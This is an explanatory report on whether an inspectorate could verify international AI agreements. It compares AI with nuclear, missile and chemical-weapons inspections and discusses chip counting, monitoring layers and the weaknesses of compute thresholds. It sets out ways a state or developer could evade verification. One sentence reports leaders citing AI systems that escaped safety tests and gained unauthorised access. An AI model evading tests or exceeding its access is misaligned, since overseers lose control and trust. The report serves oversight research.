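# Can an inspectorate verify artificial intelligence systems, and what can be checked without physical inspection?

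## What is an inspectorate, and what has it been able to verify?

An inspectorate is a body with a legal right to enter sites, examine them and report breaches of a rule. The best known is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Verification is a wider term for any process by which one party (the verifier) gains justified confidence that another (the prover) is keeping a rule, whether or not anyone visits a site. No inspectorate exists for artificial intelligence. One would check rules about AI models, such as a cap on the computing power a developer may use to train a model, or a duty to test a model before release.

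An AI inspectorate might have to establish three things: how much computing somebody did, what they computed, and how the resulting model behaves. People often confuse these, but establishing one can leave the others unknown. For example, an electricity bill may be enough to estimate how much computing a data centre did, but not to tell whether the model trained there would help someone build a weapon.

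In September 2026, leaders and ministers from 21 countries, together with the European Commission, called for mandatory testing of frontier models (the most capable of their time) and asked UN members to consider a new body that would set standards and verify compliance. The US, China, the UK, France, Japan and India had not signed, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). Norway's prime minister, who launched the appeal with Finland's president, compared the proposed body to the IAEA (News, *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development*, 2026). A day after the appeal came out, Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, asked the UN Security Council for stronger verification systems, while the United States opposed any global regulator (Hürriyet Daily News, *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules*, 2026). The Lowy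 Institute commentary *AI needs trust*, published that month, argued that the major obstacle to an agreement on slowing AI is that each signatory has a reason to cheat first unless it is confident that the others are complying.

### What there would be to inspect

A current AI model is a very large mathematical function. Its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to input, can run to hundreds of billions or more. Training software sets them by giving the model a stretch of text, comparing its guess at the next word with the real one, and adjusting every weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the guess. It repeats this over trillions of words. Further training teaches the model to follow instructions, write code or use tools. Running the finished model is called inference, and it normally leaves the weights unchanged.

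Both jobs consist mostly of huge numbers of multiplications and additions. Developers do them on AI chips, which are processors specialised for that arithmetic, and house the chips by the thousand in data centres, which supply power, cooling and the cables that let many chips work on one job. Compute means either the available computing power or the total arithmetic done for a task, which is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Ten thousand chips that each perform 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second would perform about 8.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in 100 days at full speed. Real training runs reach only part of that speed.

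The buildings and chips used to produce an AI model are bulky and expensive, but the model itself can fit on a portable drive. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes.

### How nuclear safeguards work

The IAEA's checks, called safeguards, begin with a state declaring what nuclear facilities it has, how they are laid out and how much material each holds. The operator keeps accounts of everything that enters or leaves. Inspectors go through those records and then compare them with what is physically there.

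Inspectors make the comparison in increasingly precise stages, starting with a count of the items to see whether any are missing. They then weigh some of the items and measure their radiation, and send a few samples to a laboratory for chemical and physical analysis. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the weighing and radiation measurements give the amount of nuclear material to within 1 to 10 percent, and the laboratory analysis narrows the error to between 0.1 and 1 percent. Between visits the agency relies on seals and cameras. If a seal is intact and the recordings show nothing unusual, inspectors don't have to measure the contents from scratch. Safeguards staff call this continuity of knowledge, and it is hard to rebuild once lost.

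The bookkeeping rests on one identity, which the IAEA sets out in its safeguards glossary:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

An imaginary plant that separates plutonium from spent fuel starts the year with 50 kg of plutonium, adds 800 kg, ships 790 kg and finds 57 kg at the closing count. It should have 60 kg, so 3 kg are unaccounted for. Probably nobody has taken it, because the IAEA expects a measurement uncertainty of about 1 percent (one standard deviation) for plants of this type, or roughly 8 kg on 800 kg. But 8 kg is also the agency's "significant quantity" of plutonium, the approximate amount from which it cannot rule out that a state could make a bomb. At a plant this size, inspectors cannot tell from the accounts alone whether enough plutonium for a bomb is missing, which is one reason they also use seals, cameras and extra visits.

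Countable items, such as sealed fuel assemblies, are easier to verify. At a site that holds only such items, the figure should be zero, and any other result needs explaining.

How often inspectors must check nuclear material depends on how fast a state could turn it into weapon parts. For uranium, that speed depends heavily on enrichment, the share of the uranium that is the isotope uranium-235.

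| Material | Significant quantity | IAEA estimate of time to make metal weapon components |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg | 7–10 days |
| High enriched uranium metal (20% uranium-235 or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days |
| Plutonium or high enriched uranium in pure compounds such as oxide | as above | 1–3 weeks |
| Plutonium or high enriched uranium in irradiated fuel | as above | 1–3 months |
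| Uranium below 20% uranium-235 | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

As a worst case, the estimates assume that the state already has the workshops and has tested the process. The agency's guidelines call for monthly checks of highly enriched uranium.

These checks test whether a declaration is correct, but it is harder to establish that it is complete. Inspectors discovered undeclared material and activities in some states that already had comprehensive agreements, and in 1993 the IAEA began a programme to look at each country's nuclear activity as a whole. This led to the Model Additional Protocol of 1997, which requires states that accept it to provide more information and access. Where both agreements are in force, the IAEA can draw the "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material in the state remains in peaceful use. That wording is stronger than the evidence, which is that a thorough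 search found no sign of diversion or undeclared activity.

The IAEA still inspects on a large scale. In the year before October 2026, its inspectors spent more than 14,000 days in the field at over 1,400 sites and reached conclusions for 179 states, according to News' *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant IAEA access* (2026).

### Missile plants, chemical weapons and germs

Inspectors do not always need full access to a site. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned a class of American and Soviet ground-launched missiles, was the first treaty between the superpowers to allow on-site inspection. Each side could station up to 30 inspectors at one plant on the other's territory for up to 13 years, the Americans at Votkinsk in the Urals and the Soviets at Magna, Utah. The inspectors could watch the gates day and night and patrol the perimeter, but they could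 not go inside.

Votkinsk was the hard case because the factory had made the banned SS-20 missile and still made the SS-25, which the treaty allowed. The two missiles had similar first stages and travelled in similar canisters on similar railcars, but their second stages differed in length. The Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections* records that this stage was 2.87 metres long on the SS-20 and 3.07 metres on the SS-25. So negotiators gave the Americans an X-ray scanner to measure the stage's length and diameter through the canister wall, and the right to have eight canisters a year opened. The Americans could then check whether a missile leaving the factory was an SS-20, but they learned little about anything else in the plant.

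The arrangement nearly broke down in March 1990, when Soviet officials let railcars carrying missiles leave unscanned during a dispute over the scanner's operating procedures. The US Secretary of State protested to the Soviet foreign minister. Experts from both capitals then spent five days at Votkinsk and agreed on changes, and the scanner was working by the end of the month, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Both governments wanted the treaty to survive, and the dispute did not grow into a larger political one.

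The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) works more like the IAEA, carrying out routine inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention. It can also conduct a "challenge inspection" of a member state suspected of a breach, at 12 hours' notice. Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*, doubts that these powers are very effective against a state with powerful allies. The OPCW suspended Syria's privileges in 2021 after finding it in violation, but Russia's support for Syria blocked tougher measures in the Security Council. The OPCW did not open an official investigation when the United States determined in 2024 that Russian forces had used chemical weapons in Ukraine.

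Klyman and Piliero (2024) point out in *AI and the A-bomb* that no global agency carries out inspections or enforcement under the Biological Weapons Convention. The accounting identity also works badly for germs, because a laboratory can grow a large stock from a small sample. A correct count today is therefore a poor guide to next month's stock.

### What happens when a state shuts the door

Until June 2025 the IAEA inspected Iranian nuclear facilities almost daily. Israel and the United States then bombed several of them, the agency withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and Iran has kept inspectors out of the bombed sites since. On 27 October 2026 Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, told the Security Council that it still could not verify that Iran had diverted no nuclear material. The stock of most concern is about 440 kg of uranium enriched up to 60 percent. If all of it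 is at that level, it contains some 264 kg of uranium-235, more than ten significant quantities, which is consistent with Grossi's estimate, reported by WTOP, that the stock could make up to ten bombs. Inspectors should have checked it monthly, but by then they had not done so for sixteen months. According to a restricted IAEA report of 13 November, described in The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*, the whereabouts of a further 8,599.6 kg of lower-enriched uranium were unknown.

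In the meantime, the agency's analysts could still see regular vehicle traffic in satellite images of Isfahan, at the entrance to tunnels where Iran had stored enriched material. They also observed activity at two enrichment sites but could not confirm its purpose, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* (2026). By October, Grossi had reported no sign that Iran was repairing the damaged plants. Remote monitoring gave decent evidence about construction but almost none about where the uranium was. "Nothing replaces access," Grossi told the Council, according to Arab News' *No sign Iran is rebuilding nuclear sites*.

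Iran told the IAEA in February that threats and attacks had made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable", and it has accused the US and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for military strikes. Grossi replies that no state may suspend its legal obligations unilaterally. He may well be right about the law, but the IAEA cannot force its way into a site. Its board reported Iran to the Security Council in September 2026, by 23 votes to three with eight abstentions, and in November an Iranian deputy foreign minister repeated that inspectors would not see the damaged sites until the war had ended for good, as Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين* reported. Iran still let inspectors work at the Bushehr power plant.

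### The argument over an "IAEA for AI"

The comparison with the IAEA goes back to 2023, when OpenAI suggested that advanced AI might need a similar agency and UN Secretary-General António Guterres backed the idea. Nuclear policy specialists were among the first to object.

One objection was that nobody had clearly said what the danger was. Stewart (2023), in *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence*, argued that states act together only once they agree that a threat is credible and know what it consists of. Hiroshima had made the threat from nuclear weapons clear, but he wrote that credible paths from AI to global catastrophe had yet to be established. The leaders who signed the September 2026 appeal described a much more definite danger than anyone had in 2023, citing AI systems that had escaped safety tests and gained unauthorised access to real systems.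 But Stewart's condition was consensus among states, and the two countries with the most computing power did not sign.

Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, made a more technical argument that IAEA-style verification would not work for AI. A bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and inspectors can detect tiny traces of either. AI is software with many ordinary uses, and anyone can copy an openly released model. Afina and Lewis preferred a regulator like the US Food and Drug Administration, under which AI products would be released in stages, with audits and risk assessments along the way.

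The usual reply is that AI also has a physical bottleneck. Training and running an advanced model takes specialised chips, which few countries can make, and Klyman and Piliero estimate that the United States and China together have more than two-thirds of the world's AI computing power. Some proposals would therefore have an agency track chips much as the IAEA tracks uranium. This reply is good but limited. Chips are easier to account for than plutonium in a processing plant because they come in whole units, so a count should match the records exactly.

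Klyman and Piliero themselves doubt that it goes far enough. Civilian reactors can run without uranium enriched to bomb grade, so an inspector who finds it has reason to be suspicious. Chips offer no comparable sign of misuse, because the same system that helps chemists find a new drug could help someone make a nerve agent. Counting chips therefore helps inspectors estimate how much computing a state or company could do, but gives them almost no information about what it computed or how the resulting model behaves.

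Weights are even harder to account for. The accounting identity depends on the stock falling when uranium leaves a store. Copying a file of weights leaves the original in place, so the closing stock still matches the books.

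## What could inspectors establish inside an AI data centre?

Inspectors can count chips but cannot account for copies of weights, so a visit to a data centre would settle some questions and leave others open. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, offer a useful way to sort them. Writing for the research organisation RAND, they adapted a framework from the IAEA. Companies and cloud providers would first declare, confidentially, which large groups of AI chips they own and what they use them for. The verifier would then have four subgoals:

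- confirm that declared workloads are what the prover says they are (a workload is a particular job on a set of chips, such as one training run)
- confirm that the declared models, data and code have the properties the rule requires
- confirm that known data centres are doing nothing large that is undeclared
- confirm that nobody has a large hidden site, or many small ones that add up to one

Suppose a rule forbids training a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP unless an earlier version of it has passed certain safety tests. A developer declares one data centre with 20,000 AI chips and one training run of 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, which is under the limit and needs no tests. The verifier has to find out whether that run stopped at 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, whether the same chips did a second, undeclared run, and whether the developer has another 20,000 chips somewhere else. If the developer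 later declares a run above the limit, the verifier must also check that the earlier version passed the tests.

Baker and colleagues point out that a verification regime is about as strong as its weakest subgoal, because a cheater will choose the violation that the verifier is least likely to notice. If the verifier would catch a false declaration nine times in ten but a hidden site only three times in ten, its chance of catching a careful cheater is about three in ten. Inspecting the declared site more thoroughly would barely change that.

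### A visit to the site

Much of the visit would be familiar to an IAEA inspector. Inspectors would start with a list of the data centre's hardware. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) proposes a confidential "Hardware Inventory Report" covering chips, memory, storage, networking equipment and cooling. Inspectors would count the chips in the racks, read their serial numbers and compare both with the list. They would trace the cables to see which chips can work together on one job, measure how much power the racks draw, and check the building against its plans for hidden rooms. Before leaving, they could seal equipment and install cameras or other monitoring devices.

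The chip count limits how much computation the site could have done in a given time. If each of the 20,000 chips can perform 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, they would need about 58 days to reach 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP at full speed, or about 145 days at 40 percent of full speed. The site cannot have broken the rule on its own if the chips arrived a month ago, but it could have if they arrived a year ago, and the count would not show inspectors whether it did.

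Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a University of Oxford report, expect inspections of AI data centres to be less sensitive than Cold War inspections. Inspectors walking through a data centre would see the layout, hardware and connections, which is what they came to see, and would be very unlikely to pick up other secrets by eye. This only holds if nothing else sensitive is visible at the site, so the report advises states not to put AI chips in the same place as advanced weapons.

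The number of chips is a bigger problem. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, shipped nearly 4 million data-centre chips in 2023. At one minute per chip, reading 4 million serial numbers would take about 8,300 eight-hour days, which is fewer than IAEA inspectors spend in the field in a year. Checking each chip for tampering, at one hour per chip, would take another 500,000 days.

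Inspectors would therefore have to sample the chips. If someone has altered one chip in a hundred at a large site, a random sample of 300 has about a 95 percent chance of including at least one altered chip. If someone has altered one in a thousand, the sample needs about 3,000 chips for the same chance. Inspectors also have to recognise an altered chip, and Harack and colleagues warn that nobody can check the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it. They suggest intensive inspection at the start, followed by occasional visits when the operator replaces equipment, when the verifier demands one, or at random.

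Video would be cheaper. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) recommends that companies show their chips over a secure live link to the US export-control agency or an accredited auditor. It cites the IAEA's surveillance cameras and those that UN inspectors installed at missile-engine test stands in Iraq, but notes that these were fixed in place. A video tour on an agreed day is weaker evidence because it gives no information about other days.

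### What the equipment cannot show

A rack of chips looks much the same whether it is training a model, answering customers' questions or simulating the weather. Detailed power readings from inside a data centre could not reliably distinguish kinds of workload, even when nobody was trying to disguise them, according to Harack and colleagues. Inspectors might do better with devices on the network cables, or by repeating part of a declared job on trusted chips.

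Inspecting the equipment reveals even less about how a model behaves. Nuclear inspectors could use neutron detectors to distinguish one type of missile from another, but *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) finds no comparable method for detecting harmful outcomes from an AI system before they happen. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) adds that verifying what an AI system can do requires inspectors roughly as capable as the system, whereas inspectors can count centrifuges without being as capable as the people who built them.

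Inspectors could learn more if the agreement also let them read code and data. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) discusses having them check the code for certain training runs for banned methods. If a rule limited training on AI-written text, they could also use software to look for such text in the training data. But these checks would cover only work done on monitored chips, and the developer would have to reveal some of its most valuable secrets.

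### Interviewing the staff

The staff know what they ran on the chips, so interviews can bear on all four subgoals. Inspectors can question people separately and look for contradictions in their accounts. Baker and colleagues think this has some promise because so many people work on a frontier model. In developers' own papers, they counted 287 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, including 85 core contributors, and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. These figures leave out many of the people who build and maintain the data centres. It is hard to get hundreds of people to tell the same lie, although Baker and colleagues expect that automation could shrink the teams.

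Harack and colleagues are more doubtful about interviews. A state can restrict what its staff know, choose loyal people for secret work and keep them away from inspectors. A legal duty to tell the truth does little to prevent this. Interviews also tend to stray into matters unrelated to the agreement, so Harack and colleagues expect that states would never accept a thorough interview programme when the stakes are high. They think interviews could be more than sufficient for low-stakes matters.

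This objection is strong for a secret military project but much weaker for a company questioned by a domestic regulator, because the company's employees can resign and its managers can be prosecuted for lying. Even there, interviews are probably better for finding breaches than for ruling them out, because one engineer's slip can expose a hidden training run, while consistent denials could come from an honest company or from one that has coached its staff.

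### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues group the more promising methods into six layers. If fully developed, each layer could in principle meet all four subgoals by itself. Most would still require someone to examine a device, enter a building or meet the staff.

| Layer | What it would do | What it still needs on the ground |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Sign records of what the chips did | Checks of chip designs, and of sample chips for tampering |
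| Network taps | Copy or fingerprint data passing between chips | Devices that both sides have examined, and checks of their seals |
| Analog sensors, such as power meters | Compare physical readings with declared work, alongside recomputation | The same, plus a secure site for the recomputation |
| Whistleblower programmes | Let staff report breaches | Regular meetings with staff |
| Interviews | Reveal breaches through slips and inconsistencies | Access to staff |
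| National intelligence | Gather evidence without the other side's help | No agreed access |

Baker and colleagues list cameras, checks of building plans and inspections for hidden chips separately, as supplements only, because they consider each too narrow or too easy to evade. They judge that the three layers based on people could give some assurance with little preparation, while the three technical layers need substantial research before anyone could rely on them.

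Having several layers means a cheat would have to get past all of them. Harack and colleagues give the example of two checks, one that a cheat could evade 20 percent of the time and another 5 percent. If the checks are independent, the chance of evading both is 0.2 × 0.05, or 1 percent. Independence is hard to achieve, though, because two devices in the same badly guarded room may well fail together.

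Physical access matters even for methods that report results remotely. Network taps could be spying devices, so the prover will want to scan them, take a random sample apart and watch them being made. The verifier will want seals and regular checks in case the prover tampers with the taps after they are installed. Harack and colleagues advise assuming that a competent state with unrestricted physical access to hardware can defeat any control built into it. A state that never lets inspectors in would therefore struggle to convince a rival with signed messages from its chips. This may be why inspectors are common in proposals for AI agreements. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, of which seven include on-site inspectors and six include challenge inspections.

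### When access can replace technology

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue that physical access can often substitute for technology that is not ready. They wrote the paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which holds that building powerful AI under current conditions would most likely kill everyone.

Their clearest example is location. Chips could one day report roughly where they are by measuring how long signals take to reach servers around the world, but this requires better protection against tampering than current chips have. Inspectors could instead count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. MIRI's *Summary* of the work, published in March 2026, says states could do this almost immediately.

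Access also helps inspectors check compliance with a ban on large training runs. Training across many groups of chips requires the groups to exchange far more data than answering questions in text does. States could therefore let chips communicate quickly within groups of 128 but only slowly with anything outside their group. Its proponents think this limit needs only minor changes to existing equipment, and inspectors could monitor it without reading any code.

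Access can make up for an insecure chip, but it is of little help in verifying a model's behaviour when nobody yet knows how to design some of the necessary tests. An inspectorate with full access to a model would still have to know which tests to run and how to interpret them, and MIRI wrote in 2026 that capabilities were still outpacing evaluators' ability to test them.

### Who would do the inspecting?

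In *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026) looked for guidance in the history of arms control, using an Uppsala University database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015. In treaties between two states, the parties inspected each other in 95 percent of cases, as the Americans and Soviets did at Votkinsk and Magna, and used inspectors from an institution in 4.9 percent. Treaties with more members used institutional inspectors in 47.4 percent of cases. Institutions used remote monitoring, such as permanent cameras and seals, at eight to nine times the rate of states inspecting each other.

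Based on this record, an agreement between the United States and China alone would probably begin with mutual inspection, while a treaty with dozens of members would need an inspectorate. However, the figures show only what treaties provided for, not how well those provisions worked. *Who watches the watchers* also compared two-party agreements with broader ones, and found that the broader ones had more room for consultation but weaker powers to inspect.

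Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a new organisation with three layers. A monitoring network would continuously collect data on power grids, chip exports and cloud computing, plus any data companies volunteered. Inspectors would visit the largest sites routinely and others when the data looked unusual or a member state asked. Certain anomalies would automatically trigger a challenge inspection, so that no government had to make an accusation.

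The automatic trigger sensibly addresses a real weakness, since states rarely demand challenge inspections of a country with a powerful patron. But a state could still refuse to let inspectors in, as Iran has done. The paper also leaves for later work the question of how odd the data must look to trigger an inspection.

They also worry about recruitment, because IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn about $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers working on frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The OPCW makes recruitment harder by limiting staff to seven years, and it already loses expertise as a result. The pay gap would be a serious problem mainly for hiring people to judge models, since trained technicians could count chips.

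Inspection procedures for AI would also age quickly. The Chemical Weapons Convention's procedures, introduced in 1997, still largely work because chemical weapons have not fundamentally changed. AI capabilities, by one estimate, change on a cycle of 6 to 24 months, so a treaty that fixed its procedures in detail could be out of date before enough states had ratified it.

Krawec asks what people could do before any such organisation exists. She went through 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate states, looked for an AI counterpart to each, and considered how hard it would be technically, institutionally and politically, and how long it would take. She discusses three in detail:

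- A public database of news, research papers, company announcements and leaks gets a high feasibility rating, because independent researchers could build it without anyone's permission. The IAEA's own version collects new material twice a day, and analysts check the entries by hand.
- Voluntary reporting by developers, for example of incidents or the results of safety tests, gets a medium rating because it depends on their goodwill.
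- The Hardware Inventory Report gets a low rating, because no international body has the power to demand one.

This is nearly the reverse of how the tools would rank by strength of evidence. A hardware list that inspectors have checked against the racks is much better evidence than a collection of press reports. It is rated low because the legal authority for it is missing, which a treaty could provide.

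### Which agreements could states verify?

Harack and colleagues give the broadest assessment. They judged whether states could verify each of several kinds of international agreement immediately (as of July 2025) and after five years of serious effort.

| Example agreement | In 2025 | After five years of serious effort |
|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
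| Share AI chips | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Pool resources for an international goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to emergencies involving AI computation | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computation in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

The "political limits" mean that the state sharing knowledge or chips must be willing to accept some risk of misuse. The example rule on large training runs falls under regulating computation in data centres, the category where the answer changes from no to yes.

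The authors made four deliberately pessimistic assumptions: developers will be able to train large models across scattered data centres with little loss of efficiency, so small sites matter too; better algorithms may quickly increase what a given amount of computing can achieve; militaries and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work; and treaties may have to cover that work without exposing it. A scheme that copes with these conditions should also cope with easier ones.

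They are more optimistic about engineering and politics. They estimate that a crash programme could cover a few important data centres in about a year, and that a more robust system that covers more data centres would take one to three years of intense effort. Both of their main designs need a neutral data centre that rival states trust to run tests on each other's secret data. They acknowledge that it is not yet clear whether anyone can build one.

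Their "yes" is also narrower than it might seem. For the example rule, success would mean only confirming that the earlier version of the model took and passed the required tests. Baker and colleagues' framework also does not cover whether those tests would have caught a dangerous model.

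## Does the amount of computing used show what a model can do?

The limit of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in the example rule is a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which legal or treaty duties apply. Such a threshold makes sense only if compute is a fair guide to what the finished model can do. It was a good guide for years, but it is becoming less reliable quite quickly.

### Why regulators chose compute

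A developer knows roughly how much compute a training run will use before the run begins. The EU's AI Act relies on this. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the Act's recitals say that training takes considerable planning, so a developer should know before the model is finished that it will cross the compute threshold. Regulators cannot test a model that does not exist yet, so compute is one of the few things they can act on early.

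Harack and colleagues point out that large amounts of compute also require scarce chips, which states can control more easily than the other main inputs to AI, data and algorithms (the methods a developer uses to train and run a model). In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) estimates that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, while a single cluster of a few chips can run it afterwards. The few places that could train such a model are much easier to watch than the many that could run it.

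More compute has usually meant a more capable model. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites estimates that OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, took about 1.9 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP to train and GPT-4, from 2023, took about 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup>, roughly 10,000 times as much. GPT-2 had trouble keeping a story coherent for a page, while GPT-4 could pass the American bar exam.

### From a training plan to chips and power

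For most language models, a simple approximation gives the training compute:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the words or pieces of words it learns from. Processing one token takes about two operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more. For models that use only some of their weights for each token, the formula counts only the weights in use.

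A model that uses a trillion weights for every token would therefore reach 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP after about 17 trillion tokens. Suppose the developer trains it on Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023. An H100 can perform about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, of which perhaps 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> are useful in a real run. The calculation then goes as follows:

- 10<sup>26</sup> ÷ (4 × 10<sup>14</sup>) = 2.5 × 10<sup>11</sup> chip-seconds
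- 2.5 × 10<sup>11</sup> ÷ 86,400 seconds in a day ≈ 2.9 million chip-days
- 2.9 million ÷ 100 days ≈ 29,000 chips

Each H100 uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server, network and cooling, so the site would draw about 40 megawatts, roughly the average demand of 30,000 American homes.

Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which reached data centres in large numbers in 2025, are about two and a half times as fast in the same arithmetic and need about 2 kilowatts each. The same run would take about 11,600 of them for 100 days and draw about 23 megawatts. Developers can also do part of the work in 8-bit arithmetic, which is about twice as fast.

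To tell whether a site that drew 40 megawatts for 100 days had crossed the threshold, a verifier would also need to know which chips it used and how heavily it used them. With H100s, the site would have done at most about 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, and with Blackwell chips about 1.7 × 10<sup>26</sup>.

### The thresholds now in law

The EU has the lower threshold. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, the law presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. The EU then treats the model as posing systemic risk. In the H100 example, reaching the threshold would take about 2,900 chips running for 100 days.

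California's law, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. New York's law and the Illinois act signed in July 2026 use the same threshold, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*.

The EU threshold had not changed by then either. The first substantive amendment to the AI Act, which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed many duties for other kinds of AI system, but the rules for general-purpose models went ahead as planned, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Experts and EU governments had already urged the European Commission to update the threshold. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that, as of April, the Commission had not committed to doing so.

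### How quickly a fixed threshold goes out of date

Developers need less compute each year to reach the same capability because their training methods and data improve. Researchers usually call this algorithmic progress, although better data may account for much of it.

The compute needed for a given capability falls each year, but estimates of how fast vary greatly. The most widely cited, from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, is about 3-fold a year between 2012 and 2023. That study covered only pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) covered models from 2023 to 2025, included the later stages of training, and estimated a fall of 16-fold to 60-fold a year. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* estimated about 1.6-fold a year when data and model size stayed fixed.

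Ho revisited the question in February 2026 in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. He estimated the fall at around 10-fold a year for all stages of training, with an 80 percent chance that it is between 2-fold and 50-fold.

The table shows how much computing a capability would need two years after a law passes if it needed 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP when the law passed. The last column assumes H100s running for 100 days.

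| Yearly fall in compute | Source | Compute needed after two years | Chips needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold | Gundlach | 3.9 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | 11,300 |
| 3-fold | Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | 3,200 |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI, best guess | 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | 290 |
| 60-fold | MIRI, upper figure | 2.8 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | 8 |

If the 10-fold estimate is right, then after two years a developer could train a model with the capability that worried the lawmakers using 1 percent of the computing set as the threshold. A developer who stayed just under the threshold could by then train a model that would have taken nearly 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP two years earlier.

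None of these estimates is very solid. Researchers need each model's training compute, capability and release date, but developers often keep the compute secret, and benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) soon become too easy to be useful for comparing models released many years apart. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) found yearly falls ranging from 2-fold to 400-fold, with a median of about 10-fold, and describes its method as quite unreliable. Ho concedes that one of his papers may have overstated the rate by a factor of up to nine, because it assumed that all laboratories had equally good methods.

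Single comparisons still suggest that the compute needed for a given capability is falling fast. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, did much better than GPT-3, from 2020, on a broad test of knowledge, although both took the same amount of compute to train. Ho calculates from this that the compute needed falls 2-fold to 5-fold a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a similar range of 2-fold to 6-fold. Even at 3-fold a year, a compute threshold left unchanged for two years would miss models that reach the same capability with a ninth of the compute.

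The largest training runs are growing about 5-fold a year and have probably passed 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, according to the same report. Mondaq cites a projection of about 30 models above that level by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. A fixed threshold therefore covers a growing number of models that are no longer among the most capable, and it misses smaller models that can do what the models it was set to cover could do.

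Lawmakers would have to correct these two errors in opposite directions. They would have to raise the threshold over time to keep a disclosure law aimed at a few leading developers, but lower it over time in a treaty meant to prevent anyone from building a model with some dangerous capability.

Another Epoch AI figure, which is easy to confuse with these, measures price. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. For example, Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, report that the cost of scoring 75 percent on a PhD-level science test fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents within 18 months.

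The 13-fold figure refers to the cost of running a trained model. That cost also falls when chips get cheaper or sellers cut their margins, neither of which changes the training compute. A developer who trains a small model on far more text than usual uses extra compute in training but gets a model that is cheaper to run. Regulators should therefore not use the figure to adjust a training-compute threshold.

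### What the training total leaves out

Post-training covers the stages of training after pretraining. The EU's cumulative count should include it, but a FLOP used in post-training can add more capability than one used in pretraining. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for the earlier GPT-4.5 because it put more post-training into a smaller model. A regulator who ranked the two by compute would have put GPT-4.5 first, although it is the weaker model.

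Training thresholds do not count inference, the computing used to run a model. Many current models write long chains of reasoning before they answer, and they often do better when they write more. Running a model takes about two operations per weight for each token, so a trillion-weight model that writes 100,000 tokens of reasoning uses about 2 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP. It would have to do this 500 million times to match a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. A user could use a thousand times the usual amount of inference on one hard problem without changing the model's legal status. Barnett notes that this gap matters less if producing a dangerous result takes a lot of inference, because only large clusters could do it and a verifier might already be monitoring those.

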